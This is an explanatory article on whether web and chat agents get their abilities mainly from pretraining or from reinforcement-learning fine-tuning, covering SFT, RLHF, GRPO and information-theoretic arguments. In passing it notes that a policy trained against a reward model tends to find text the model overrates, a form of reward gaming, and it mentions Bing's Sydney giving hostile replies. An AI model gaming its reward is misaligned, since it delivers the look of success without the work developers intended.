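# Pretraining and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning as sources of capability in web and chat agents

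## How a pretrained model is turned into a chat or web agent

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training, and so are web agents, which search shops, fill in forms and edit pages for a user. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on much less data, chosen for the job. Fine-tuning usually begins with examples of good behaviour and goes on to reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

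How much of a finished agent's ability comes from pretraining, and how much from later training? When RL raises an agent's score, has it created a new ability or made an existing one more reliable?

### The agent loop and the harness

A chat assistant and a web agent run the same loop, in which the model receives an observation and produces an action. In chat, the observation is the conversation so far and the action is a reply. On the web, the observation is a text version of the current page and the action is a single command, such as clicking element 7 or typing a date into element 22. The browser carries out the command, and the model receives the new page along with a record of its earlier actions. This continues until the model issues an exit command or reaches its step limit.

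Each web action helps determine which page the agent sees next, so early mistakes make later steps harder. *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that logs out of an account and then has to edit that account's profile.

A web agent needs a program, called the harness, to connect the model to the browser. The harness converts the page into text, writes the instructions at the top of the prompt, turns the model's output into a browser command and limits the number of steps. The design choices are often mundane. For example, in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) cut long pages to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) because their hardware could not handle more, and tested whether to show the agent an error message after an invalid command.

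None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but it can change the score a great deal. Wei and colleagues tested several models on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of sites such as a forum, a shop and a map. They ran each model with two versions of the same instructions, one of which told it to reason before each command. Without any further training, the reasoning instruction raised the share of tasks OpenAI's o4-mini completed from 15.9% to 36.9%, and its average number of steps from five to ten. Two much smaller models also improved, from 3.2% to 6.1% and from 4.8% to 8.5%. If two agents differ in both their training and their harness, the gap between their scores is therefore weak evidence about the training.

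### Pretraining

The input to pretraining is text, most of it from the internet, cut into tokens. At every position the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares this with the token that actually comes next. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. A token to which the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. What comes out is a base model, meaning a model that has been through pretraining and no fine-tuning.

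A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models in the example correctly name George W. Bush. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar year 2009, while Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model built on Llama 3.1, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, attribute the mismatch to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions.

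Browsing poses a more basic obstacle because a base model does not know the format of the commands. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues said they collected human demonstrations for this reason when building *WebGPT*, an early browsing agent from OpenAI. They credited pretraining, however, with the reading comprehension and much of the writing ability that the task requires.

Many developers now end pretraining with a phase called mid-training, in which they keep the next-token loss but switch to a smaller, higher-quality selection of text, often with more mathematics and code. The boundary between mid-training and the rest of pretraining is loose, and a model released as "base" may well have been through both.

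### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. For a chat assistant, the examples are conversations, which developers put into a fixed template with special markers around each speaker's turn so that the model can distinguish questions from answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers leave out the user's tokens so that the model learns to produce replies rather than predict questions. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is typically one or two orders of magnitude lower than in pretraining, according to Lambert. Early recipes used around ten thousand examples, whereas Tülu 3 used about a million.

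For a web agent the examples are recorded sequences of pages and commands, and SFT on them goes by the name of behaviour cloning. If $h_t$ is the history of pages and actions up to step $t$, and $a_t$ is the command the demonstrator gave next, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h_t, a_t)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ denotes the same language model, here called the policy, the usual RL term for a rule that selects actions. The demonstrator can be a script instead of a person. Wei and colleagues cloned from a public set of 9,460 trajectories, all recorded by scripts that other researchers had written to solve each type of task.

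The cloning loss doesn't measure whether the agent completed the task, and the agent gets no practice on pages that no demonstrator visited, including those it reaches after its own mistakes.

Training on examples from a stronger model is a form of distillation. Vattikonda and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model attempt web tasks, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on only the successful runs. They used this as a warm start, a round of SFT before RL that trains the model until some of its own attempts succeed. Distillation makes it harder to tell where an ability came from, because a student can learn through SFT what its teacher learned through RL.

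### Rewards from human preferences

Imitation is also unlikely to take a model far beyond the people it imitates, which is why Nakano and colleagues collected comparisons as well as demonstrations. In a comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$.

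To get from choices to numbers they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the pairs, with $y_c$ the response that the rater chose and $y_r$ the one that the rater rejected. Since only differences enter the formula, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A high reward means that raters would probably prefer the response to its rivals, which is some way short of meaning that the response is correct.

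Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy against this score. The model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The full objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

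Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over responses that the new policy writes. A response that has become twice as likely contributes $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the model must gain to offset each nat of divergence. Without this penalty, the policy tends to find text that the reward model overrates, because the reward model only approximates what people want.

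A reward model is also useful without RL. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the weights unchanged but takes $n$ times the computation for every answer. Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 or 64 samples, depending on the size of the model. They also called the method rejection sampling, a term other researchers use for fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring samples. Best-of-n can return only what the unchanged model already produces within $n$ tries, which makes it a natural baseline for RL against the same reward model.

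### Rewards from an automatic check

For some tasks, a program can decide whether an attempt succeeded, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running code against tests. The web tasks that Wei and colleagues used have three kinds of check: whether the agent's answer matches an expected string, whether the agent finished on the right page, and whether a script finds the required change on the site. RL that uses the results of such checks as rewards, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

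The algorithms are the same as in RLHF, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 5* of his RLHF course that current training mixes both kinds of reward, so the clean distinction between them is mostly useful for teaching. Many developers who train on mathematics remove the KL penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero, because a correct answer is harder to fake than a high score from a reward model. Vattikonda and colleagues also left the penalty out for web agents, after early experiments showed that it slowed training and brought no gain. According to Lambert, the penalty is now coming back for agents trained on long tasks, where it helps keep training stable.

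An RL algorithm needs to know whether a reward was better or worse than expected. That difference is called the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It has the model attempt the same task $G$ times and judges each attempt against the rest of the group:

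$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose an agent tries eight times to find a shop's best-selling product and succeeds twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each success therefore receives an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure receives $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Other results for a group of eight are as follows.

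| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The advantages then enter the objective that training maximises. Token $t$ of attempt $i$ contributes

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

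and the objective is the average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each attempt and then over the $G$ attempts. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current model gives to the token, divided by the probability under the model that produced it. The clipping limits how far a single batch of attempts can move the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value that Wei and colleagues used, a token in a successful attempt earns nothing further once its probability has risen by 20%. Only the model's own tokens count. *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains agents to use a search engine, masks out the text that the engine returns, and web agents get the same treatment for the contents of pages.

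Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a successful run with three pointless clicks makes those clicks more likely too. They can become less likely only through comparison across many runs, because pointless clicks also appear in failed runs. This method is crude, but it requires only a success or failure result at the end of the task.

When all eight attempts in a group fail, the rewards give no direction in which to move the weights. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The advantages are also 0 when all eight attempts succeed, because every reward again equals the mean. Vattikonda and colleagues discard such groups.

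How often this happens depends strongly on how good the model already is at the task. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, about 10% of groups of eight will contain no success. That share rises to 92% at a 1% chance and 99% at a 0.1% chance. With GRPO, the model therefore learns fastest from tasks it solves some of the time, and many developers select for these, for example by keeping only problems with a pass rate between 20% and 80%. For tasks the model almost never solves, developers first need something else, such as a warm start, easier versions of the task or far more attempts.

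Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. As the table shows, dividing gives a lone success more than two and a half times the weight of a success in an evenly split group. One variant of GRPO drops the division to remove this bias towards very hard and very easy tasks. Lambert points out the drawback that this gives less weight to a single success on a hard problem, which may be the attempt the model can learn most from.

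### Base models and starting models

The 2022 sequence of SFT, reward model training and then RL is now one recipe among many. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, went through SFT, a long stretch of RLVR, a second round of SFT on filtered outputs mostly from the RL-trained model, and a final round of RL with mixed rewards. In 2026, several developers train a separate specialist model for each field using SFT and RL, then distil the specialists into one model.

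As a result, the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) from which an RL experiment begins has often already had a good deal of fine-tuning. Many papers still call it the "base model" or give it a name that sounds like one. Wei and colleagues report their main results for "Qwen2.5-3B" and "Llama3.1-8B", but according to an appendix these are the instruction-tuned versions. Both went through behaviour cloning before RL, and RL on the larger model began from a checkpoint released by the developers of WebRL, a rival method. *DeepSeekMath* also began RL from an instruction-tuned model.

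The model an experiment begins from, whatever training it has had, is better called the starting model, so that "base model" can keep its narrow meaning of a model with no fine-tuning. The distinction matters because a gain over the starting model measures only what one stage of training added. If the starting model was already instruction-tuned, the experiment cannot separate the contribution of pretraining from that of the earlier fine-tuning.

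## The case that pretraining supplies most of the capability

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team that applied it to language models, argued in January 2023 that the method did not yet matter much to the bottom line. He thought imitation learning worked nearly as well and that developers had cruder ways to fix the obvious problems, though he expected RLHF to matter more with time. This was one of his arguments in a defence of his early work on RLHF, published shortly after ChatGPT came out. Some people in AI safety thought that work had done harm by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development.

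One critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the 2020 model that had attracted far less attention. Christiano disagreed. OpenAI had already released one model tuned on examples (text-davinci-002) and a similar one tuned with RLHF (text-davinci-003), and the head-to-head comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest gap. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its training as a conversational assistant, its easy access, and the fact that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

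That was an informal judgement about one kind of RL and one generation of chatbots, made before developers began training on verifiable rewards at scale. It also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much either adds beyond pretraining.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made the broader case in July 2026, when RLVR was well established. He thinks RLVR clearly contributes a great deal to what models can do, but that imitative learning, by which he means pretraining and SFT together, contributes vastly more than RL. He counts SFT as RL, however, when a company runs it on the published reasoning of another company's RL-trained model.

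One of Byrnes's reasons is that models' reasoning, though sometimes strange, is mostly legible. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and RLVR generally rewards only the result, so the reward does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Byrnes argues that if RL had thoroughly remade these models, their reasoning would look like random tokens from a dozen languages. Critics answered that a model can write legible text while using words in shifted senses or leaving out much of its computation, much as a mathematician can reach an insight without words and then explain it in ordinary ones. Byrnes accepts that RL can add some new ways of thinking without making the text unreadable. Legible reasoning is good evidence that RL has not rebuilt the whole model, but it is little help in judging how much ability a small change can add.

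### RL as reweighting

The mathematical case starts from the RLHF objective, with the starting model $\pi_0$ as the reference. For a fixed prompt, one can combine the reward and the KL penalty, whose weight is $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives

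$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

The best policy is thus the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled. A response with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, every successful response gets the same multiplier, so the best policy succeeds more often than the starting model but keeps the successful responses in the same proportions relative to one another.

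The odds of success rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. How much this raises the success rate depends heavily on the model's initial success rate.

| Success rate of the starting model | Success rate of the best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 95.7% |
| 0.01% | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% |

On this account RL is an amplifier, and earlier training determines whether there is anything to amplify.

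But the result assumes a KL penalty, which many developers leave out when they train on verifiable rewards. Without the penalty, any policy that always succeeds is optimal, even if it barely resembles the starting model. The rule that a sequence with zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability after training also rules out little, because a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero.

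In practice the limit comes from sampling, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. But this limit changes during training, because each new batch of attempts comes from the updated model. Byrnes gives the example of a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row, where the model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is $10^{-20}$, so no practical amount of sampling would produce a solution. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%. (Training could not start on this problem with a reward only at the end, so the model would have to improve on shorter problems first.) Byrnes would not call the result a new ability, because the model could already do every step, but others might reasonably call it one, because the model can now solve a problem that it had almost no chance of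 solving before.

If RL only reweights, imitation should be able to replace it. Sampling many attempts and running SFT on the successful ones would aim at the same distribution that $\pi^*$ approaches as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. The 2025 paper *RL in Name Only?* makes a related argument. RL theory describes an agent moving between the states of a world, but researchers usually define the state in language-model training as just the text the model has produced so far. The paper argues that a problem this degenerate doesn't really need GRPO and the rest of the RL apparatus. That definition of the state suits a mathematics answer better than a web task, where much of the text the model reads comes from the site.

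By contrast, AI researcher Beren Millidge writes in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that, in practice, repeated SFT on a model's own successful attempts does not achieve the gains that RL does. He cites no experiments for this and labels the whole essay speculative. If he is right, one possible reason is that GRPO also learns from failures, which filtered imitation discards.

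### How far selection moves a model

Best-of-n sampling gives a way to measure how much one can gain purely by choosing among a model's existing responses. Rank all the responses the starting model might write by reward, and let $u$ be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples its density is $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence between the two is

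$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the average of $\ln u$ under the new density is $-1/n$. Ties in reward can only make the divergence smaller. For 4, 16 and 64 samples, the numbers used for WebGPT, the formula gives 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats. The largest of these is 4.6 bits for an entire answer.

Pretraining changes a model much more than reinforcement learning does. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that it takes about 16 bits to pick one token from a typical vocabulary, and that late in pretraining the model needs only about 3 more bits to identify the next token. The difference is about 13 bits per token, or 1,300 bits for a 100-token answer.

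RL can go beyond best-of-64, though still not far by this measure. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a task from 0.1% to 90%. Whatever method achieved this, the new policy must differ from the old one by at least

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.001} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.999} = 5.9 \text{ nats}$$

since sorting responses into successes and failures can only hide differences between two policies, never add any. Best-of-64 with a perfect checker would raise the same 0.1% to just 6.2%, and reaching 90% would take about 2,300 samples per task. So an RL run with this result saves a great deal of sampling, yet 5.9 nats is only 8.5 bits.

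Byrnes makes the same comparison with invented numbers. In his example, a random policy accomplishes a task with probability $10^{-100}$, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. He chose 0.1% with experiments by Yue and colleagues in mind, in which models without RLVR could usually solve the same problems as RLVR-trained ones if they had enough attempts. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit of selection, imitation supplied 322 bits and RL supplied 10. The idea is that most of the work in finding a good answer is narrowing an enormous space of possibilities to a few candidates, after which picking the right one is comparatively easy.

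The ratio of 322 to 10 depends on the assumed length of the answer, though, which is arbitrary. A probability of $10^{-100}$ is the chance of producing a particular 20-token text by picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. If the answer were 40 tokens long, imitation would get credit for 654 bits and RL still for 10, even if the task were no harder. Much of imitation's credit in this calculation is for producing grammatical text at all.

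A user can't tell a success rate of $10^{-100}$ from one of 0.0001%, and even 0.1% is useless for most purposes, so nearly all of the practical benefit comes from the last 10 bits. Byrnes agrees that these last bits matter a lot in practice. They matter even more for web agents, which often can't make a thousand attempts and keep the best. For example, an agent that has already placed the wrong order can't discard that attempt.

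### One bit per attempt

Another argument concerns how much a model can learn from each kind of training. In pretraining, the model learns a little from every token. Ord puts the amount at 3 bits per token, and the size of GPT-4 gives this figure some support. He takes GPT-4 to have about $10^{12}$ parameters, or $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits of storage, after training on about $10^{13}$ tokens, which also comes to 3 bits per token.

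In RL with a pass/fail reward, the model receives at most one bit of information for each complete attempt. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. At those lengths, the reward provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. Longer tasks reduce this further. The evaluation organisation METR let OpenAI's o3 use up to 16 million tokens per task on software and research problems, and o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a typical attempt used a million output tokens, which would put the reward below one millionth of a bit per token.

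One full bit is also the best case. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the result of an attempt carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which reaches 1 only when $p$ is 50%. At a success rate of 10% it is 0.47, at 1% it is 0.08 and at 0.1% it is 0.011, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs almost 90 of them to gain a single bit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar calculation and stressed the consequence, that pretraining must first bring the model to a reasonable pass rate. Millidge agrees, and sees this as the reason mid-training has become so important. Ordinary internet text contains few examples of an agent working through a task, so developers add such examples before RL begins.

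Byrnes infers from these numbers that even if RLVR used half of all training compute, it might account for only 0.01% of the information a model takes in. He adds that it would also account for about 0.01% of the change to the weights, unless the learning rates differ greatly. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because GRPO applies the reward to every token in the attempt, so a single bit can still produce a large update.

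The first step is sounder, but Ord himself gives reasons not to rely on it too heavily. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than that from either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit for an attempt, which carries more than one bit of information. Finally, some information is more useful than other information. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while pretraining also teaches details such as the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards.

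Millidge builds his reply to the puzzle on this last point. He accepts the bit count but notes that RL often produces strong gains within as few as ten training steps, too few to be useful in pretraining. He argues that this is because every bit of reward concerns what developers want, while pretraining spreads its bits over predicting everything, most of which has no bearing on whether the model completes a given task. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that since a working RL training program fits into about 500 lines of Python, a general method of reasoning or learning may take up much less information than a store of facts and matter much more.

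For web agents, the one-bit limit is also less strict than it looks, because each attempt brings in pages that the model did not write. The loss excludes the text of those pages, but training reinforces commands that the model issued in response to them, so some information about the site, though it is unclear how much, can also reach the weights.

Millidge's account, if anything, strengthens the claim that RL depends on pretraining. Older RL systems that learned Atari games with no prior training needed vast amounts of play to reach a level that people reach in minutes, because they had to learn everything from the reward, including how to interpret the images on the screen. The same sparse signal works quickly on a language model because pretraining has already supplied almost everything else the task requires. Millidge concludes that RL can solve tasks that require only a few bits of information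 beyond what the model can already do, but that it could not train a model to use language from scratch.

RL from scratch has worked very well in a few domains. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, surpassed centuries of human chess and Go knowledge in training runs of up to 72 hours. Byrnes cites it as an example of RL building a large body of knowledge, and argues that RL on language models does nothing comparable, because the models absorb knowledge that people have already built and RL then adjusts it. Board games are unusually well suited to RL, since a computer can play millions of them and score each one perfectly.

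Ord notes that a DeepMind game-playing agent could be superhuman at Go and still unable to play noughts and crosses against a child. He suspects that RL's shortage of information also limits the breadth of what models learn, so they become very good at the tasks developers train them on but gain fewer abilities that nobody planned for. If he is right, pretraining's share of capability depends on which tasks are tested, and will look smallest on the mathematics and coding problems that developers pick for RL.

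### What developers spend on RL

AI companies spend a lot on RL, which seems odd if RL adds little capability. A firm that wanted the most capability for its money would shift spending from RL to pretraining until an extra dollar spent on either bought the same improvement.

But that reasoning is about what the last dollar of spending adds, while the claim about pretraining is about the model's total capability. Pretraining has steeply diminishing returns. On a common estimate, the part of the loss that training can still remove falls with compute $C$ roughly as $C^{-0.05}$, so ten times the compute removes only 11% of it. A company that has already spent heavily on pretraining can therefore gain more by spending on RL, even if pretraining supplied most of the model's capability. Byrnes adds that companies would happily get the same improvement through imitation, which is cheaper, and do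 so whenever there is a stronger model to distil from, but a company at the frontier has no such model.

How training compute is split between pretraining and RL is mostly guesswork. Ord supposed that RL added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models in 2024. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had used as much compute as pretraining, and Ord thought that October that the other leading companies were probably not far behind. Byrnes cites a guess of 20% for RLVR in 2026, which came from a reader who had asked an AI model, and says that the true figure could be above 50%. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. According to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this total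 includes RL, but the company did not say how much of it was RL.

So RL's share could plausibly be a fifth or more than half, and it has certainly grown. Lambert recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared learning by prediction to a cake, supervised learning to the icing and RL to the cherry on top. Lambert notes that, with agents, RL may now use more compute than the cherry suggests. In a November 2026 talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, he said that the resources needed for complete post-training (all the fine-tuning that follows pretraining) were putting it out of many researchers' reach, as had happened with pretraining by early 2023.

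In a second essay of October 2025, Ord argued that RL scales badly. In a chart OpenAI had published for its o1 model, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in the inference compute used on each problem raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, matching the second improvement with RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. Figures for o3 fitted the pattern, with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raising accuracy from 26% to 88%. Ord combined this with other researchers' estimates of how inference compute trades off against pretraining, and concluded that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require about a million times more RL compute. He argued that the early gains had taken little compute only because RL started from almost nothing.

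This chain of estimates is long and rests largely on one company's charts for one kind of mathematics test. It also assumes that training methods stay the same. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that many recent capability gains had come from better algorithms and not just more compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If that is also true of RL, a trend from 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to how much RL compute improves capability now.

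Ord also found that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one case, and that RL improved accuracy only somewhat when he held the length fixed. He counts this against RL, since users must pay for the extra reasoning every time. It is a weaker argument about where ability comes from, because RL enabled the models to use the extra length productively.

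The most direct evidence on pretraining's recent contribution comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. This loss does not depend on RL. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, date the acceleration to February 2026 and find that the loss has since fallen about seven times faster than before. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

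If the numbers are correct, they are hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining produced most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But they don't contradict Byrnes, whose claim is about everything a model can do, including what GPT-4 could already do in 2023.

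## The case that reward-based training creates capability

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published his defence, was the critic who called RLHF roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano had said that supervised training on good dialogues would have worked about as well, and Habryka thought this was probably the crux of their disagreement. He argued that RLHF is much more flexible about what behaviour it can train. Training a chatbot by imitation requires somebody to write the good dialogues, which Habryka expected to be far more laborious and to give developers less control over details such as whether the model says something controversial. He considered controversial statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

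Someone replied to him that OpenAI had very probably written such dialogues anyway, as it did for InstructGPT, and that earlier chatbots failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker. The same person conceded that supervised fine-tuning works less well.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and it became notorious under the name Sydney for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka thought it was a natural experiment because he took it to be a model tuned on chat transcripts without RLHF. He called it economically unviable and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. His account of the training rests on another commenter's guess. Sydney also failed more in conduct than in ability, so at best the case shows that RLHF made a capable model usable.

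Habryka's point about demonstrations applies well beyond chat. A reward requires only a person or program that can recognise a good result, whereas a demonstration requires someone to produce one. A commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that writing a checker for a mathematics problem takes much less human work than writing out every step of the solution. The same is true of many web tasks, where a short script can confirm that a shop has received the right order. Enough good demonstrations might have taught the same skills, but if producing them takes too much work, the model in practice gets those skills from RL.

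### What the builders of web agents report

OpenAI released two browsing agents in early 2025 and credited RL with much of what they could do. The first, Operator, reads screenshots and controls a virtual mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes Operator's model as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through RL. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised fine-tuning, partly on human demonstrations, taught the model to read a screen and click accurately. RL then added reasoning, error correction and the ability to adapt to unexpected events.

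OpenAI gave RL even more of the credit for the second agent, deep research, which searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. According to *Introducing deep research* (2025), the agent learned to plan a search, and to backtrack when necessary, through end-to-end RL on hard browsing tasks. "End-to-end" means that one model makes all the decisions and training rewards it for the final result. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) adds that through RL the model learned even to search, click and scroll. Another model graded its answers against either a known answer or a list of criteria.

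Two leaders of the project, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, explained the choice in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin's earlier startup built agents as a graph of operations, in which a person fixed the overall sequence and language models made decisions at certain points. These agents worked as prototypes but soon failed in real use, because nobody could anticipate every situation and the models had never trained on the decisions they had to make. Fulford said that research involves too many unpredictable steps for anyone to script. They were comparing RL with hand-written workflows, so the interview doesn't show that RL beats imitation.

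In *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI said that good examples for a model to imitate are hard to produce for long tasks in changing environments, and that a model trained on them adapts poorly when its tools change. Its agent takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and explores more than 200 web addresses. The company reported that RL accounted for almost all of the agent's rise from 8.6% to 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects.

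The reward for Kimi-Researcher depended on the outcome, with one refinement. In a correct run of $T$ steps, step $i$ received

$$r_i = r\,\gamma^{\,T-i}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

where $r$ is the reward for the outcome. If $\gamma$ were 0.95, the first action would receive 63% of the reward in a 10-step run but only 23% in a 30-step run. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid pointless clicks, which a plain success-or-failure reward reinforces whenever the run succeeds.

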